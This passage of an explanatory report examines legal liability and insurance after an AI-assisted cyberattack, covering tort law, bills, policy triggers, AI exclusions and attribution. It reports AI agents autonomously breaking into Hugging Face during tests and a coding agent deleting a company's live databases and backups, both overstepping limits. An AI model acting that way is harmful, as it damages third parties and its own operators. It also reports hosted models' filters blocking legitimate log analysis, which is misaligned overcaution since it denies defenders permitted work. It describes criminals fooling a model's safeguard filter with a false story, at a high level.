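A bystander can sue the maker of a defective product without having bought it, so being a stranger to the AI company is less of a problem for victims in product liability. However, this area of law developed around goods like cars and ladders, and the customer of a hosted model gets access to a service on someone else's computers. Weil and colleagues think AI agents may largely escape product liability if companies structure them as services.

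A federal court rejected that argument in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother alleges that a company's chatbots were responsible for her son's suicide. According to Moody's *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026*, the court refused to dismiss her product claims because they concerned features of the software, such as the lack of an age check, and not the ideas the chatbot expressed. The parts maker's complaint would also be about features, such as a filter that accepted a false story. But the ruling only let the case continue, and it concerned a user's death, not an attack on a third party.

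Section 230, the 1996 law that largely shields websites from liability for what their users post, may not help AI companies much. According to a Moody's report cited in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, this is because these companies materially contribute to the content.

The parts maker would usually have to describe a safer design that was reasonable to adopt. A model that refuses all hacking work would have protected it, but honest technicians need that work done. A better candidate is a model that asks for proof of permission before it accesses a network. A court would weigh the burden of that check against the harm, much as it would in a negligence case. This helps the victim, which can point to the faulty filter without proving which employee was careless. A claim about missing warnings would fail because the attacker already knew he was committing a crime.

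Developers' liability for open-weight models is also disputed, because criminals can remove the safeguards. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter AI rules, would treat the developer as the manufacturer unless somebody else had altered the AI model substantially and unforeseeably. Removing safeguards is a substantial change but a foreseeable one, so the developer would probably still count as the manufacturer.

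### Abnormally dangerous activity

A firm that blasts rock with dynamite must pay for the damage it causes, however careful it was. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US law, applies this rule to uncommon activities that create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care.

Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities fits misuse badly, because millions of people use frontier models, the parts maker's losses are mostly financial, and a criminal is by definition not taking reasonable care. Supporters can reply that very few companies train the models. The Future of Life Institute also argues that proving negligence is an impossible burden when the evidence is inside the developers' laboratories. That complaint is fair, but courts could deal with much of it by ordering companies to hand over their logs.

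An older version of the test also weighs the activity's value to the community, and AI companies would cite AI's benefits to medicine and science. Weil and colleagues think most courts won't extend the rule to AI agents unless a major event pushes them to, but they advise companies not to rule it out.

### Vicarious liability

Employers must pay for wrongs that their employees commit at work, even if the employers were careful in hiring and supervising them. Several scholars want to apply the same rule to AI agents. But an employer is liable only if the employee is, and no court has held software liable for a wrong. The Restatement (Third) of Agency calls computer programs instruments of the people who use them. One scholar replies that its drafters were thinking of much simpler programs.

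Even if courts treated AI agents like employees, the agent in the hypothetical attack was working for the attacker, who chose the targets and gave the orders. Weil and colleagues suggest that courts might treat the developer as the employer when the user is unsophisticated, but it is hard to describe this attacker that way. The attacker, who can't pay, would most likely be the one liable.

The argument for compensation is stronger when an agent attacks somebody during the AI company's own tests, as in the Hugging Face break-in. Since January 2026, California has also barred defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). The rule wouldn't help the parts maker, because the AI company's defence would be that a person was directing the AI.

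### Losses of money alone

Negligence and product liability law mainly cover injuries to people and damage to property. US courts often refuse to compensate strangers for pure economic loss, which is lost money that doesn't result from either. After a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of people from their homes, local businesses sued the gas company for lost trade. California's Supreme Court ruled against them in 2019, partly because it saw no sensible way to limit who could be compensated. A leak or a cyberattack can cause losses for suppliers, their suppliers and so on.

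This may be the parts maker's biggest obstacle. Its lawyers would argue that the attacker damaged its servers and that the lost profit followed from the damage. Courts disagree about whether wiped data or unusable software counts as property damage. The parts maker probably has a better chance of recovering the $1.2 million for investigating and rebuilding machines than the $0.8 million for the contract. Customers that merely waited for parts have almost no chance of recovering their losses.

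The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims sue hackers for response costs and for revenue lost while systems are down, but it expressly rules out suits over negligently designed software.

### The European directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It settles some questions that US courts find difficult. Software is a product, even if customers only reach it over the internet. A court can presume that a product is defective if a defect is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. A manufacturer can't reduce what it owes a victim because a third party, such as a hacker, contributed to the harm.

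The parts maker would still get nothing under the directive, which compensates only individuals. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that the victim uses at least partly outside work, and the loss of data that the victim uses only outside work. If the attacker also wiped an employee's family photos, the employee might have a claim.

The EU never adopted a companion AI Liability Directive. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) interprets both measures as recognition that people harmed by AI struggle to prove their cases. For now, companies seeking compensation have to rely on each country's general law. French law has no general bar on recovering pure economic loss, while German negligence law mostly excludes it. Since courts often apply the law of the place where the harm happened, an attack on 40 firms in ten countries could leave one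 AI company facing ten sets of rules.

### Lawsuits so far

As of early December 2026, no organisation hacked by an AI company's customer seems to have sued that company. Some victims may not know which model the attacker used, and others may have accepted their insurer's payment.

The closest cases concern other kinds of misuse. In *St. Clair v. X.AI*, a woman says that users had the company's chatbot turn photographs of her into sexually explicit images. She is suing the company, not the users, on claims including negligence and product defects. Barnes & Thornburg's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026) described the case in February as at an early stage, with the court's view of the claims still unknown. OpenAI also faces more than 30 lawsuits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to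 court over rogue AI behaviour*. A ruling in any of these cases would show how judges treat claims by third parties, though the law protects people from injury and invasions of privacy more than it protects a factory's profits.

The lawsuits over cyberattacks are about agents that acted on their own. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a public interest law group, sued OpenAI on 29 September over the Hugging Face breach, as Lotz (2026) reported in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. Hugging Face isn't a party to the suit. The group bases its right to sue on the staff time and money it spent dealing with the incident, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*.

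In November, four nonprofits sued five AI developers in San Francisco. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks a court order, as its title suggests, not compensation. Even if such a suit succeeds, a liability insurer might pay only the legal bills. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic has described liability for autonomous AI as an open legal question.

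### When the victim's insurer sues

Many victims won't need to sue, because their own cyber insurers will pay them. Suppose the parts maker's policy has a $250,000 retention and covers everything except the lost contract. The insurer pays $3.23 million, and the parts maker bears the other $1.05 million. The insurer can then pursue the parts maker's claim against the AI company to recover what it paid, a right called subrogation. Weil and colleagues similarly expect motor insurers to pay for self-driving car crashes and then pursue the manufacturers.

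The insurer gets only the rights its customer had, so if the parts maker can't recover pure economic loss, neither can its insurer. The two may also compete for the same money. In many US states, a policyholder must recover its whole loss before its insurer gets anything, unless the policy has a different rule. Under that rule, if the AI company settled for $2 million, the parts maker would take its $1.05 million first and the insurer would get the remaining $950,000.

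The insurer also has to decide whether suing is worth it. With a 10% chance of full recovery, its claim is worth $323,000, so it won't spend $600,000 on lawyers. But if it insured five of the 12 victims and paid them $8 million in total, its claims would be worth $800,000, and much of the evidence would be the same for all five. Insurers with many customers among the victims are therefore the most likely to sue, and one success would encourage other insurers to do the same.

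First-party claims become liability claims when the victims' insurers seek repayment from the AI company. Here, twelve firms claim on their own cyber policies, and their insurers then pursue one AI company, whose liability policy may have a single limit. If the same insurer covered both the parts maker and the AI company, it would gain little by suing, since it could end up paying itself.

Subrogation also depends on the AI company being able to pay. Companies can be judgment-proof too, meaning that their assets can't cover their potential liabilities (Trout, 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*). The largest AI companies could easily cover the losses from an attack like this one, but perhaps not from thousands of them.

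### What users agree to

AI companies' terms of use typically forbid crime, limit what the company owes its customers, and require customers to reimburse it for claims that their misuse causes. These terms don't bind the parts maker, because a contract can't take away the rights of someone who never agreed to it. The attacker did agree to them, so he owes the AI company reimbursement, but that debt is worth as little as the one he owes the parts maker.

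The terms matter more when the customer has money. A business that sells a coding tool built on the model may have promised to cover the AI company's losses. If a criminal uses that tool, the smaller firm and its insurer could end up paying. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would void such terms between businesses. In Anthropic's 2026 case, criminals used a firm's stolen key for three weeks. That firm could face a similar demand, depending on what its contract says about stolen keys.

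A victim may also be a customer of the AI company. If the parts maker had used the same model for its invoices, the AI company might argue that the liability limits in its terms apply, and the parts maker's insurer would face the same argument when it tried to recover what it had paid. The argument looks weak when the loss had nothing to do with the parts maker's own account, but it could still delay payment.

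### Bills that would change the answer

Congress has not passed a law that settles when AI companies must compensate victims. The proposal that most directly addresses misuse is the AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced in autumn 2026. The bill would make developers civilly and criminally liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack but did not build in reasonable safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Most frontier developers test for hacking ability, so a case would probably depend on which safeguards were reasonable.

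The AI LEAD Act, introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law. Victims could sue over a defective design if they showed that a better one was feasible, and terms that unreasonably limit liability would be unenforceable, as Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* explains. A discussion draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026 would expressly cover financial harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). That coverage could matter more to the parts maker than anything else in these bills. In October, Representative Lori Trahan published a draft CLAIM Act to make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026).

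Some state bills go further but protect different people. New Jersey's A5607, which is still in committee, would make chatbot providers strictly liable for injuries to users, according to National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*. That liability wouldn't cover the parts maker, which isn't a user.

Other proposals would protect AI companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes plans to grant them immunity in return for outside audits and disclosure. In 2005, Congress barred most lawsuits against gun makers over crimes committed with their guns. A similar law for AI companies would leave the parts maker and its own insurer with nearly all of the loss.

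Most of the claims above arise under state law, so federal law could also limit liability by overriding it. The Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft from June 2026, would for three years override state laws that specifically regulate AI development, but it would keep generally applicable laws (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Ordinary negligence claims would therefore probably survive. A Senate draft combines a duty of care for AI firms with an override of state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), so its effect on victims would depend on whether they could sue over the new duty.

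Bills that this Congress doesn't pass will lapse in early January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Democrats are already preparing legislation on company liability (EconoTimes, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*, 2026). Their majorities, at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), are too small to override a veto without Republican help. President Trump has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation, but his administration has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety (Eastland, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, 2026). A liability bill may therefore have a better chance of becoming law than most AI bills.

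## Which insurance policies pay

A lawsuit against the AI company could take years and may fail, so the parts maker's first money will probably come from its own insurer. An insurance policy pays only if a certain event, called its trigger, has happened, and only for the kinds of loss it lists. Most of the policies held by the parts maker, its customers and the AI company would pay nothing for the attack, even those that look relevant.

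| Policy | Who holds it | Trigger | Does it pay after this attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Parts maker | Somebody gets into its systems without permission | Yes, up to the limit |
| Crime | Parts maker | Theft of money, or a payment that a fraudster obtained | No, because the firm lost no money this way |
| Property | Parts maker | Physical loss or damage | Probably not |
| Contingent business interruption, often part of a cyber policy | Parts maker's customers | A failure at a supplier stops the customer's work | Only if the wording includes suppliers like the parts maker |
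| Cyber | AI company | A break-in to the AI company's own systems | Probably not |
| Technology errors and omissions | AI company | A claim that its mistake caused a loss | More likely than its other policies |
| General liability | AI company | A claim for injury or property damage | Possibly, for the disabled servers |
| Directors' and officers' | AI company and its managers | A claim that the managers ran the company badly | Not for the parts maker's claim |

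Insurers disagree about which policies should cover AI losses. At a 2026 conference in Philadelphia, the general counsel of Berkley Cyber Risk Solutions argued that AI is mostly an issue for directors' and officers' insurance. A manager at Hartford Steam Boiler replied that cyber policies should clearly cover security and privacy breaches, according to Fakti.bg's *Insurers argue over who will bear the risk of artificial intelligence*. In September 2026, the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM described four kinds of AI loss: payment fraud using a deepfake (a fake video or recording of a real person), a data breach, a faulty output that harms an outsider, and an outage at an AI provider. They wrote that each kind involves different policies but didn't name the policies, as Hinton (2026) points out in *One AI Failure, Four Policies*.

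### The parts maker's cyber policy

A typical cyber policy covers unauthorised access to the policyholder's computers, malicious code and denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system with traffic. Stewarts notes that these triggers apply "regardless of who or what the perpetrator is". The parts maker therefore doesn't need to know whether the attacker used an AI model, or which one. It only has to show that somebody got in without permission, which its investigators can usually do from its logs.

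Insurers seem to accept for now that cyber policies cover AI attacks. QBE told Reuters that its cyber policy still covers the losses if an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. Stewarts expects brokers and policyholders to fight any exclusion for AI attacks, because a cyber policy with that exclusion might not be worth buying.

Cover also begins before the firm knows what happened. The British insurer Beazley pays for lawyers and computer experts after "an actual or reasonably suspected data breach or security breach". Without the word "suspected", a firm might have to pay for an investigation that found nothing. A sample policy from Chubb covers incident response, business interruption, extra expenses, data recovery and extortion expenses. That list includes nearly every item in the parts maker's loss but not the lost contract, so the parts maker needs added cover for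 reputational harm.

Cyber policies may not cover thefts in which criminals take money without breaking into anything. Kennedys' *Deepfake deception* points out that these policies often require a failure of the policyholder's network security, and a fake phone call that persuades an employee to make a payment isn't one. Policies also commonly exclude state-sponsored attacks, so coverage can depend on who the attacker is even when the tools used don't affect it.

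### Crime, property and the customers' own cover

Crime insurance covers stolen money, and the parts maker has lost none. But suppose the attacker read another company's email, copied an invoice and persuaded an accounts clerk there to send him $285,000, the average theft in At-Bay's 2025 claims. The company's crime policy might cover "computer fraud", but US courts have disagreed about whether that includes such payments. In *Apache v. Great American* (2016), a federal appeals court ruled for the insurer because the fraudulent email was only incidental to payments that employees had approved. In *Medidata v. Federal Insurance* (2018), another appeals court made the insurer cover a $4.8 million transfer that staff made after receiving emails with a forged sender.

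Insurers also sell cover for social engineering, the industry's term for tricking employees, but usually with a low sublimit. If the sublimit is $100,000, the victim bears $185,000 of the $285,000 theft, or more if the policy has a retention.

Property insurance covers physical loss or damage, such as a fire, but the attacker disabled the parts maker's servers without harming the hardware. For destroyed data, a standard US property form pays only $2,500 a year unless the policyholder has bought more, and many property policies exclude malicious cyberattacks. If the attacker had made a machine overheat and catch fire, the parts maker might not have been covered by either its property or its cyber policy, since many cyber policies exclude physical damage. Some insurers do cover this kind of loss, and *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) cites AIG's CyberEdge Plus as an example.

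The parts maker's customers lose money too. Suppose one of them makes pumps, keeps three days of parts in stock and earns $50,000 of gross profit a day. If the parts maker stops for nine days, the pump maker loses six days of gross profit, or $300,000. Nobody broke into the pump maker's computers, so it needs contingent business interruption cover, which many policies limit to failures at IT suppliers such as cloud hosts. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that a Coalition policy for Canadian firms also covers security or systems failures at suppliers outside IT. Without such wording, the pump maker would almost certainly bear the $300,000 loss itself.

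### The AI company's policies

AI companies hold the usual corporate policies, including general liability and cyber, according to brokers quoted by Hindustan Times. They would struggle to claim on the cyber policy for this attack, because the attacker was a paying customer who didn't break into their systems. Some cyber policies also cover claims that the policyholder's computers passed malicious code to someone else's. But the AI company's computers sent their output to the attacker's agent, which ran the commands from a machine he controlled, so an insurer would probably say that he transmitted the code. Stewarts suggests that cover for "system failure" might apply, but a model that did what its user asked hasn't obviously failed.

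In Anthropic's 2026 case, criminals broke into a firm's systems and stole its AI key. That firm is in a better position to claim, because the break-in triggers cover for its own losses and perhaps for claims by the later victims.

Technology errors and omissions insurance, or tech E&O, covers claims that a technology company's mistake caused somebody a loss. It normally covers purely financial losses, which general liability mostly leaves out. A claim alleging a wrongful act, such as a careless error, triggers the policy. The parts maker could make such a claim by alleging that the company's filter failed to catch an obvious lie, or that its staff ignored an account probing 40 firms. The insurer will usually pay for the defence even if the allegation turns out to be false.

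Tech E&O is less useful if the victim alleges no mistake. Stewarts doubts that a claimant could succeed by showing that an agent had "gone rogue" without also showing that the company failed to take reasonable steps. Some policies cover only claims connected with services the company sells to its customers, so insurers could dispute a claim from a victim who is not a customer.

Defence costs often count towards a tech E&O limit. Suppose the AI company has a $10 million limit and a $1 million retention, spends $2 million fighting the parts maker, and then owes it $3.85 million, the 90% share from the earlier example. The insurer pays $4.85 million of the $5.85 million total. If the insurer treats all 12 claims as one event, that leaves $5.15 million for the other 11 victims, whose losses total $10.7 million.

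General liability insurance covers injuries and property damage caused by an "occurrence", which roughly means an accident. The standard US form does not count electronic data as tangible property, so wiped files are not property damage. But property damage does include the loss of use of a physical object, and in *Eyeblaster v. Federal Insurance* (2010) a federal appeals court accepted that this could cover a computer that no longer worked properly. The parts maker could argue that it lost the use of its servers, which didn't work for nine days. Describing the loss this way would also help it avoid the rule on pure economic loss. The insurer would reply that the standard form also excludes damages arising from the loss of electronic data.

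Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance covers claims about how managers ran a company. If the company's shares are publicly traded, the policy normally covers the company itself only for claims about those shares. It would not help with the parts maker's claim, but it might help if shareholders alleged that the managers had hidden how often criminals used the model. It may also pay for some regulatory investigations.

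### Whose intent counts

The rule against insuring deliberate harm doesn't block claims over this attack, because the attacker isn't insured under anyone's policy. The standard general liability form excludes injury or damage "expected or intended from the standpoint of the insured", so the exclusion applies only if the AI company expected or intended the harm, whatever its customer intended.

The AI company's own knowledge is more likely to threaten its cover. Suppose an employee reported the account on the third day and a manager kept it open because the customer was paying. The insurer could then argue that the company expected the harm. Courts usually require the company to have been almost certain that harm would follow, and failing to foresee an attack it should have foreseen is only negligence. In California, where several AI companies are based, the insurance code bars cover for a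 policyholder's wilful acts but not for its negligence. The parts maker's lawyers therefore have a reason not to prove that the company knew exactly what was happening, because they might win a bigger verdict but lose the insurance money that would have paid it.

Insurers also have to decide whose knowledge counts as the company's when it has thousands of employees. Chubb's sample policy defines a "Control Group" that includes the chief executive, the general counsel and the risk manager. Policies often use lists like this so that a company doesn't lose its cover because of a dishonest junior employee.

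When an agent attacks somebody without instructions, the insured company's own software has caused the harm. Hugging Face could make a simple claim on a cyber policy, since an intruder entered its systems without permission. OpenAI's insurer might argue that the models acted deliberately and that OpenAI is responsible for their actions. Stewarts thinks policyholders should reply that only humans can have intent. Courts would then look at the instructions and supervision that people gave. Since nobody at OpenAI told the models to attack a real company, the break-in looks more like carelessness, which liability insurance is meant to cover, than intent. No court seems to have decided the question.

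An agent can also do damage with access it was given. In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS Software deleted the company's live databases and their backups in nine seconds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). The agent used a valid key with too many permissions. Because nobody had broken in, a cyber policy might not cover the loss. Zhu argues that insurers should agree in advance how to divide claims with mixed causes among cyber, tech E&O and other policies.

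### Silent AI

Most of these policies don't mention AI. An insurer has silent AI exposure when a policy neither includes nor excludes an AI-related loss, so the insurer may have to pay for a loss it didn't consider when it set the price.

Insurers went through the same thing with cyberattacks. In June 2017, malicious software called NotPetya spread around the world, and the drug maker Merck claimed about $1.4 billion from its property insurers. They refused to pay, citing an exclusion for war, but New Jersey courts ruled against them in 2022 and 2023. Many insurers had written property policies with fires and storms in mind and had never priced the risk of a computer virus. In 2019 the insurance market Lloyd's of London told its members to state in each policy whether it covered cyber losses, starting with property policies in 2020. Many property insurers then excluded cyber losses, and firms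 that wanted cover had to buy cyber insurance.

CyberCube, which models cyber risk, expects AI to follow a similar path. It predicts that insurers will exclude AI risks they can't assess, expressly cover others in the policies where they belong, often with sublimits, and consider separate AI policies for the rest.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that certifies and insures AI agents, found that more than 90% of insurers' AI exposure is silent, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). Researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI co-authored the study with others. Some people in the industry called its warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell AI insurance. The exposure was concentrated in cyber, D&O, general liability and tech E&O policies, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability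 as agent risks multiply*.

When an AI system is misused in an attack, it matters much less whether the victim's cyber policy mentions AI than whether the AI company's liability policies do. Cyber insurers have charged for break-ins for years, and AI mainly changes how many happen and how bad they are. But an insurer that sold a software company tech E&O cover a few years ago probably never considered that strangers might sue the company over a customer's crimes.

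RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) studied insurers' filings with US regulators, along with lawsuits, incidents and state laws. According to Hinton's summary, *RAND Read The Filings* (2026), the report found that insurers exclude AI, cover it expressly or don't mention it, and that the last group is the largest. A policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover a loss, but a dispute is more likely.

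### Exclusions written for AI

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy wording for US insurers. Hinton reports that its forms appear in more than 80% of US property and casualty policies. In January 2026, ISO introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI.

| Form | Policy it changes | Cover it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, such as defamation |
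| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Separate cover for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reproduces the texts of all three exclusions, which apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI. They define it as "a machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and can create content, including code. A frontier model clearly fits this definition. If the AI company's general liability policy contains CG 40 47, the insurer can refuse the claim whether or not disabled servers count as property damage.

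The forms don't require the policyholder to have used the AI. Suppose the attacker had used his agent to change the settings on one of the parts maker's machines, and the machine had injured a visitor. The visitor would sue the parts maker, and its insurer could argue that the injury arose out of generative AI. National Law Review notes that "arising out of" is often broader than businesspeople expect, and that AI may not have to be the only cause.

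Some insurers have gone further. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* reports that Berkley's "absolute" exclusion for D&O, errors and omissions, and fiduciary policies removes coverage for claims over "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". Hamilton Insurance Group's exclusion covers claims "in any way involving" generative AI, according to Policyholder Pulse. If the parts maker's shareholders sued its directors over poor security, an insurer with wording like Hamilton's could refuse to pay because the attacker used a generative AI model. An exclusion that applied only to claims "for" an AI error would be much narrower. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* advises buyers to look closely at this wording.

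It isn't clear how many policies contain the new exclusions. Bloomberg Law cites a review that found 2,369 generative AI exclusions filed for general liability policies in 49 states by mid-2026. But insurers file wording with regulators so that they can use it, and some may never use it. AIG filed exclusions but said it had no plans to implement them, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reported that Verisk expected insurers to adopt its forms quickly, but Hinton notes that RAND had no data on how many had.

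Buyers can also resist AI exclusions. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) suggests that policyholders may have the most influence over whether the exclusions are adopted, through what they buy and what they negotiate at renewal. A large AI company can use a specialist broker to negotiate each clause, but a parts maker with $150 million in revenue may not notice a new exclusion in its renewal documents.

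According to Bloomberg Law, policyholders should worry more about older exclusions that don't mention AI. For example, a tech E&O policy that excludes cyber incidents could leave the AI company without cover for the parts maker's claim.

### Endorsements that add cover

An endorsement changes a policy's standard wording and can add or remove cover. In March 2024 the insurer Coalition (2024) introduced an endorsement that counts a security failure caused by AI as a security failure under its cyber policies. The endorsement also extended cover for fraudulent transfers to instructions sent "through the use of deepfakes or any other artificial intelligence technology". Coalition says its main cyber policy now includes AI-specific events in its definition of a security failure.

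The transfer wording adds more for victims of misuse than the security wording, because break-ins were normally covered already. It would help with a theft like the one from the engineering firm Arup, which lost $25.6 million after an employee joined a video call on which everyone else was fake. Coalition (2025) later added cover for deepfakes that damage a firm's reputation but involve no theft. The endorsement pays for a forensic report, legal work to remove the fake from online platforms, and a public relations firm, but its announcement doesn't mention lost sales.

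Hinton also describes an AXA XL endorsement for companies developing their own AI applications, which covers poisoned training data, infringement of the rights to training data and violations of the EU AI Act. It wouldn't help the parts maker, but it might help an AI company. However, Bloomberg Law warns that some AI policies cover only a listed model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the policyholder can't explain. Either restriction could rule out an AI company's claim over extortion carried out with its frontier model, because no company would declare extortion as a purpose and nobody can fully explain such a model.

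In May 2026, researchers published a comparison of 55 AI-related threats with 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions. Three people, with help from language models, reviewed insurers' public materials for each of the 1,430 combinations and found enough evidence to code 461. Insurers expressly covered the threat in 243 of those, or 53%, excluded it in 91 and left it unclear in 127.

The researchers coded three products as expressly covering losses from cyberattacks by criminals who use AI: ordinary cyber insurance, Coalition's endorsement, and a liability policy for autonomous systems from the Lloyd's insurer Apollo. They coded none as excluding these losses. Ordinary cyber insurance and Coalition's endorsement also covered phishing emails improved by AI, but Berkley's exclusion applied to them. Three products covered deepfake fraud. Six expressly covered tricks that get past a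 model's safeguards, while ordinary cyber and tech E&O policies were unclear. These results fit the parts maker's case, in which the victim's cyber policy pays and the AI company's cover is uncertain.

The comparison is based on what insurers say in public, not on what they have paid. The researchers warn that actual contracts would probably show a smaller share of explicit cover. In a follow-up, some of them matched the threats to 3,054 real incidents and found little relation between cover and need. Seven products covered model drift (the gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes), which had no recorded incidents. Deepfake fraud was the most frequent recent problem.

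### What the parts maker receives

Suppose the parts maker's cyber policy has a $3 million limit and a $250,000 retention, and pays no more than $500,000 for reputational loss. (The earlier subrogation example used a larger policy with no cover for the lost contract.) Some policies pay for a stoppage only after a waiting period, often several hours, but this one has none.

| Loss | Amount | Covered amount |
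|---|---|---|
| Remediation | $1.20m | $1.20m |
| Lost gross profit | $1.48m | $1.48m |
| Overtime and temporary staff | $0.30m | $0.30m |
| Legal advice and notification | $0.50m | $0.50m |
| Lost contract | $0.80m | $0.50m |
| Total | $4.28m | $3.98m |

The insurer subtracts the $250,000 retention from the covered loss, which leaves $3.73 million. That is more than the limit, so the insurer pays $3 million. The parts maker bears the remaining $1.28 million, made up of the retention, $300,000 of the lost contract and the $730,000 above the limit.

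If a shortage of responders raises the total to $5.05 million, as in the earlier example, the insurer still pays $3 million and the parts maker's share rises to $2.05 million. A 12-hour waiting period would reduce the covered loss by about $82,000 without changing the insurer's payment.

Separate limits can greatly reduce the loss a policyholder bears. Insurance Journal reports that Coalition's Canadian policy can put breach response costs under their own limit. If the parts maker had a separate $2 million limit for its remediation and legal costs, the other $2.28 million of covered loss would fit within the main limit. The insurer would pay the full $3.73 million, and the parts maker would bear $550,000.

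An AI sublimit has the opposite effect. Infosecurity Magazine describes firms with $5 million of cover that might receive only $500,000 for an AI claim. If the parts maker's policy has a $500,000 sublimit for any loss involving AI, it receives $500,000 and bears the remaining $3.78 million. It would receive $3 million if a criminal had carried out the same attack by typing every command himself. A sublimit that applied only to deepfake fraud wouldn't affect this claim.

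The sublimit also gives the parts maker a reason not to find out how the attacker worked. To sue the AI company, it needs evidence that the attacker used that company's model, but its own insurer could use the same evidence to pay $2.5 million less. At the Philadelphia conference, AXA XL's head of cyber claims for North America said that after a breach an insurer may never know for sure whether the attacker used AI.

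## Showing what part the AI played in an attack

The parts maker can collect its $3 million from its insurer without showing that the attacker used AI, but other payments depend on facts that are much harder to establish. This work, which people tend to call attribution, involves five separate questions, and a firm may have a good answer to one and none to the others.

| Question | What depends on the answer | Who has to prove it |
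|---|---|---|
| Did the attacker use AI? | Whether an AI exclusion or sublimit reduces the victim's payment | Usually the victim's insurer |
| Which model was it, and whose? | Which company the victim or its insurer can sue | The victim or its insurer |
| Who was the attacker? | Recovery from him, reimbursement of a ransom, and whether several claims count as one event | Whoever relies on the answer |
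| Did the model make a difference? | Whether the AI company owes compensation | The victim or its insurer |
| Was a state behind the attack? | Whether a state-backed exclusion removes the victim's cover | The victim's insurer |

The last column matters because the party that has to prove a fact loses if nobody can establish it. US courts generally make the insurer prove that an exclusion applies, though they are less consistent about sublimits. Missing evidence therefore tends to help the parts maker in a dispute with its own insurer and hurt it in a claim against the AI company.

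The attacker's identity can matter a lot to the AI company even if he has no money, because it can help show whether the attacks were one campaign. Stewarts points out that thousands of agent actions might count as one event, several separate attacks or a series with one cause. Suppose the AI company, with its $10 million limit and $1 million retention, owes 90% of the 12 victims' $15 million, leaving out defence costs. If one man's campaign is one event, the company bears the retention once and the insurer pays the full $10 million. If each attack is a separate event, the retention applies 12 times. The company owes the 11 firms other than the parts maker about $877,000 each on average, so if their losses are similar, the insurer pays nothing towards their claims and only $2.85 million towards the parts maker's.

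Sanctions are another reason to ask who the attacker was. US law forbids payments to certain groups, so a victim that wants its insurer to reimburse a ransom needs some idea of who is demanding it.

### Traces in the victim's network

Servers and login systems record connections, logins and sometimes individual commands. These records can show fairly well that a program chose the commands, because a person can't type thousands of them in a night or react to an error message within a second. After the July 2026 break-in, Hugging Face used its own AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. The agents rebuilt the timeline, listed the passwords and keys that the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoys in hours instead of the usual days.

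Even with this log, Hugging Face could not tell whose model the agent used, or whether it was hosted or open-weight. Most victims will have the same difficulty, because the commands come from a machine the attacker controls and the model never connects to the victim.

It can be hard to tell whether an attacker used AI. Criminals ran fast automated scripts long before they had AI agents, so speed alone is weak evidence. An attacker who has a model write his tools but runs them by hand may leave no sign of AI. The insurer Allianz Commercial found that AI's part in a loss can be hard to identify, quantify or attribute, according to IT-Online. Insurers may record such a loss simply as a cyber or crime claim, which distorts their statistics.

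AI safeguards can also hinder the investigation. Hugging Face first tried to analyse its log with hosted frontier models, but their filters blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands. It switched to an open-weight model on its own machines, which also kept the passwords in the log from leaving the company. A parts maker with a small IT department would probably have to pay an outside firm to do this analysis.

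### The AI company's records

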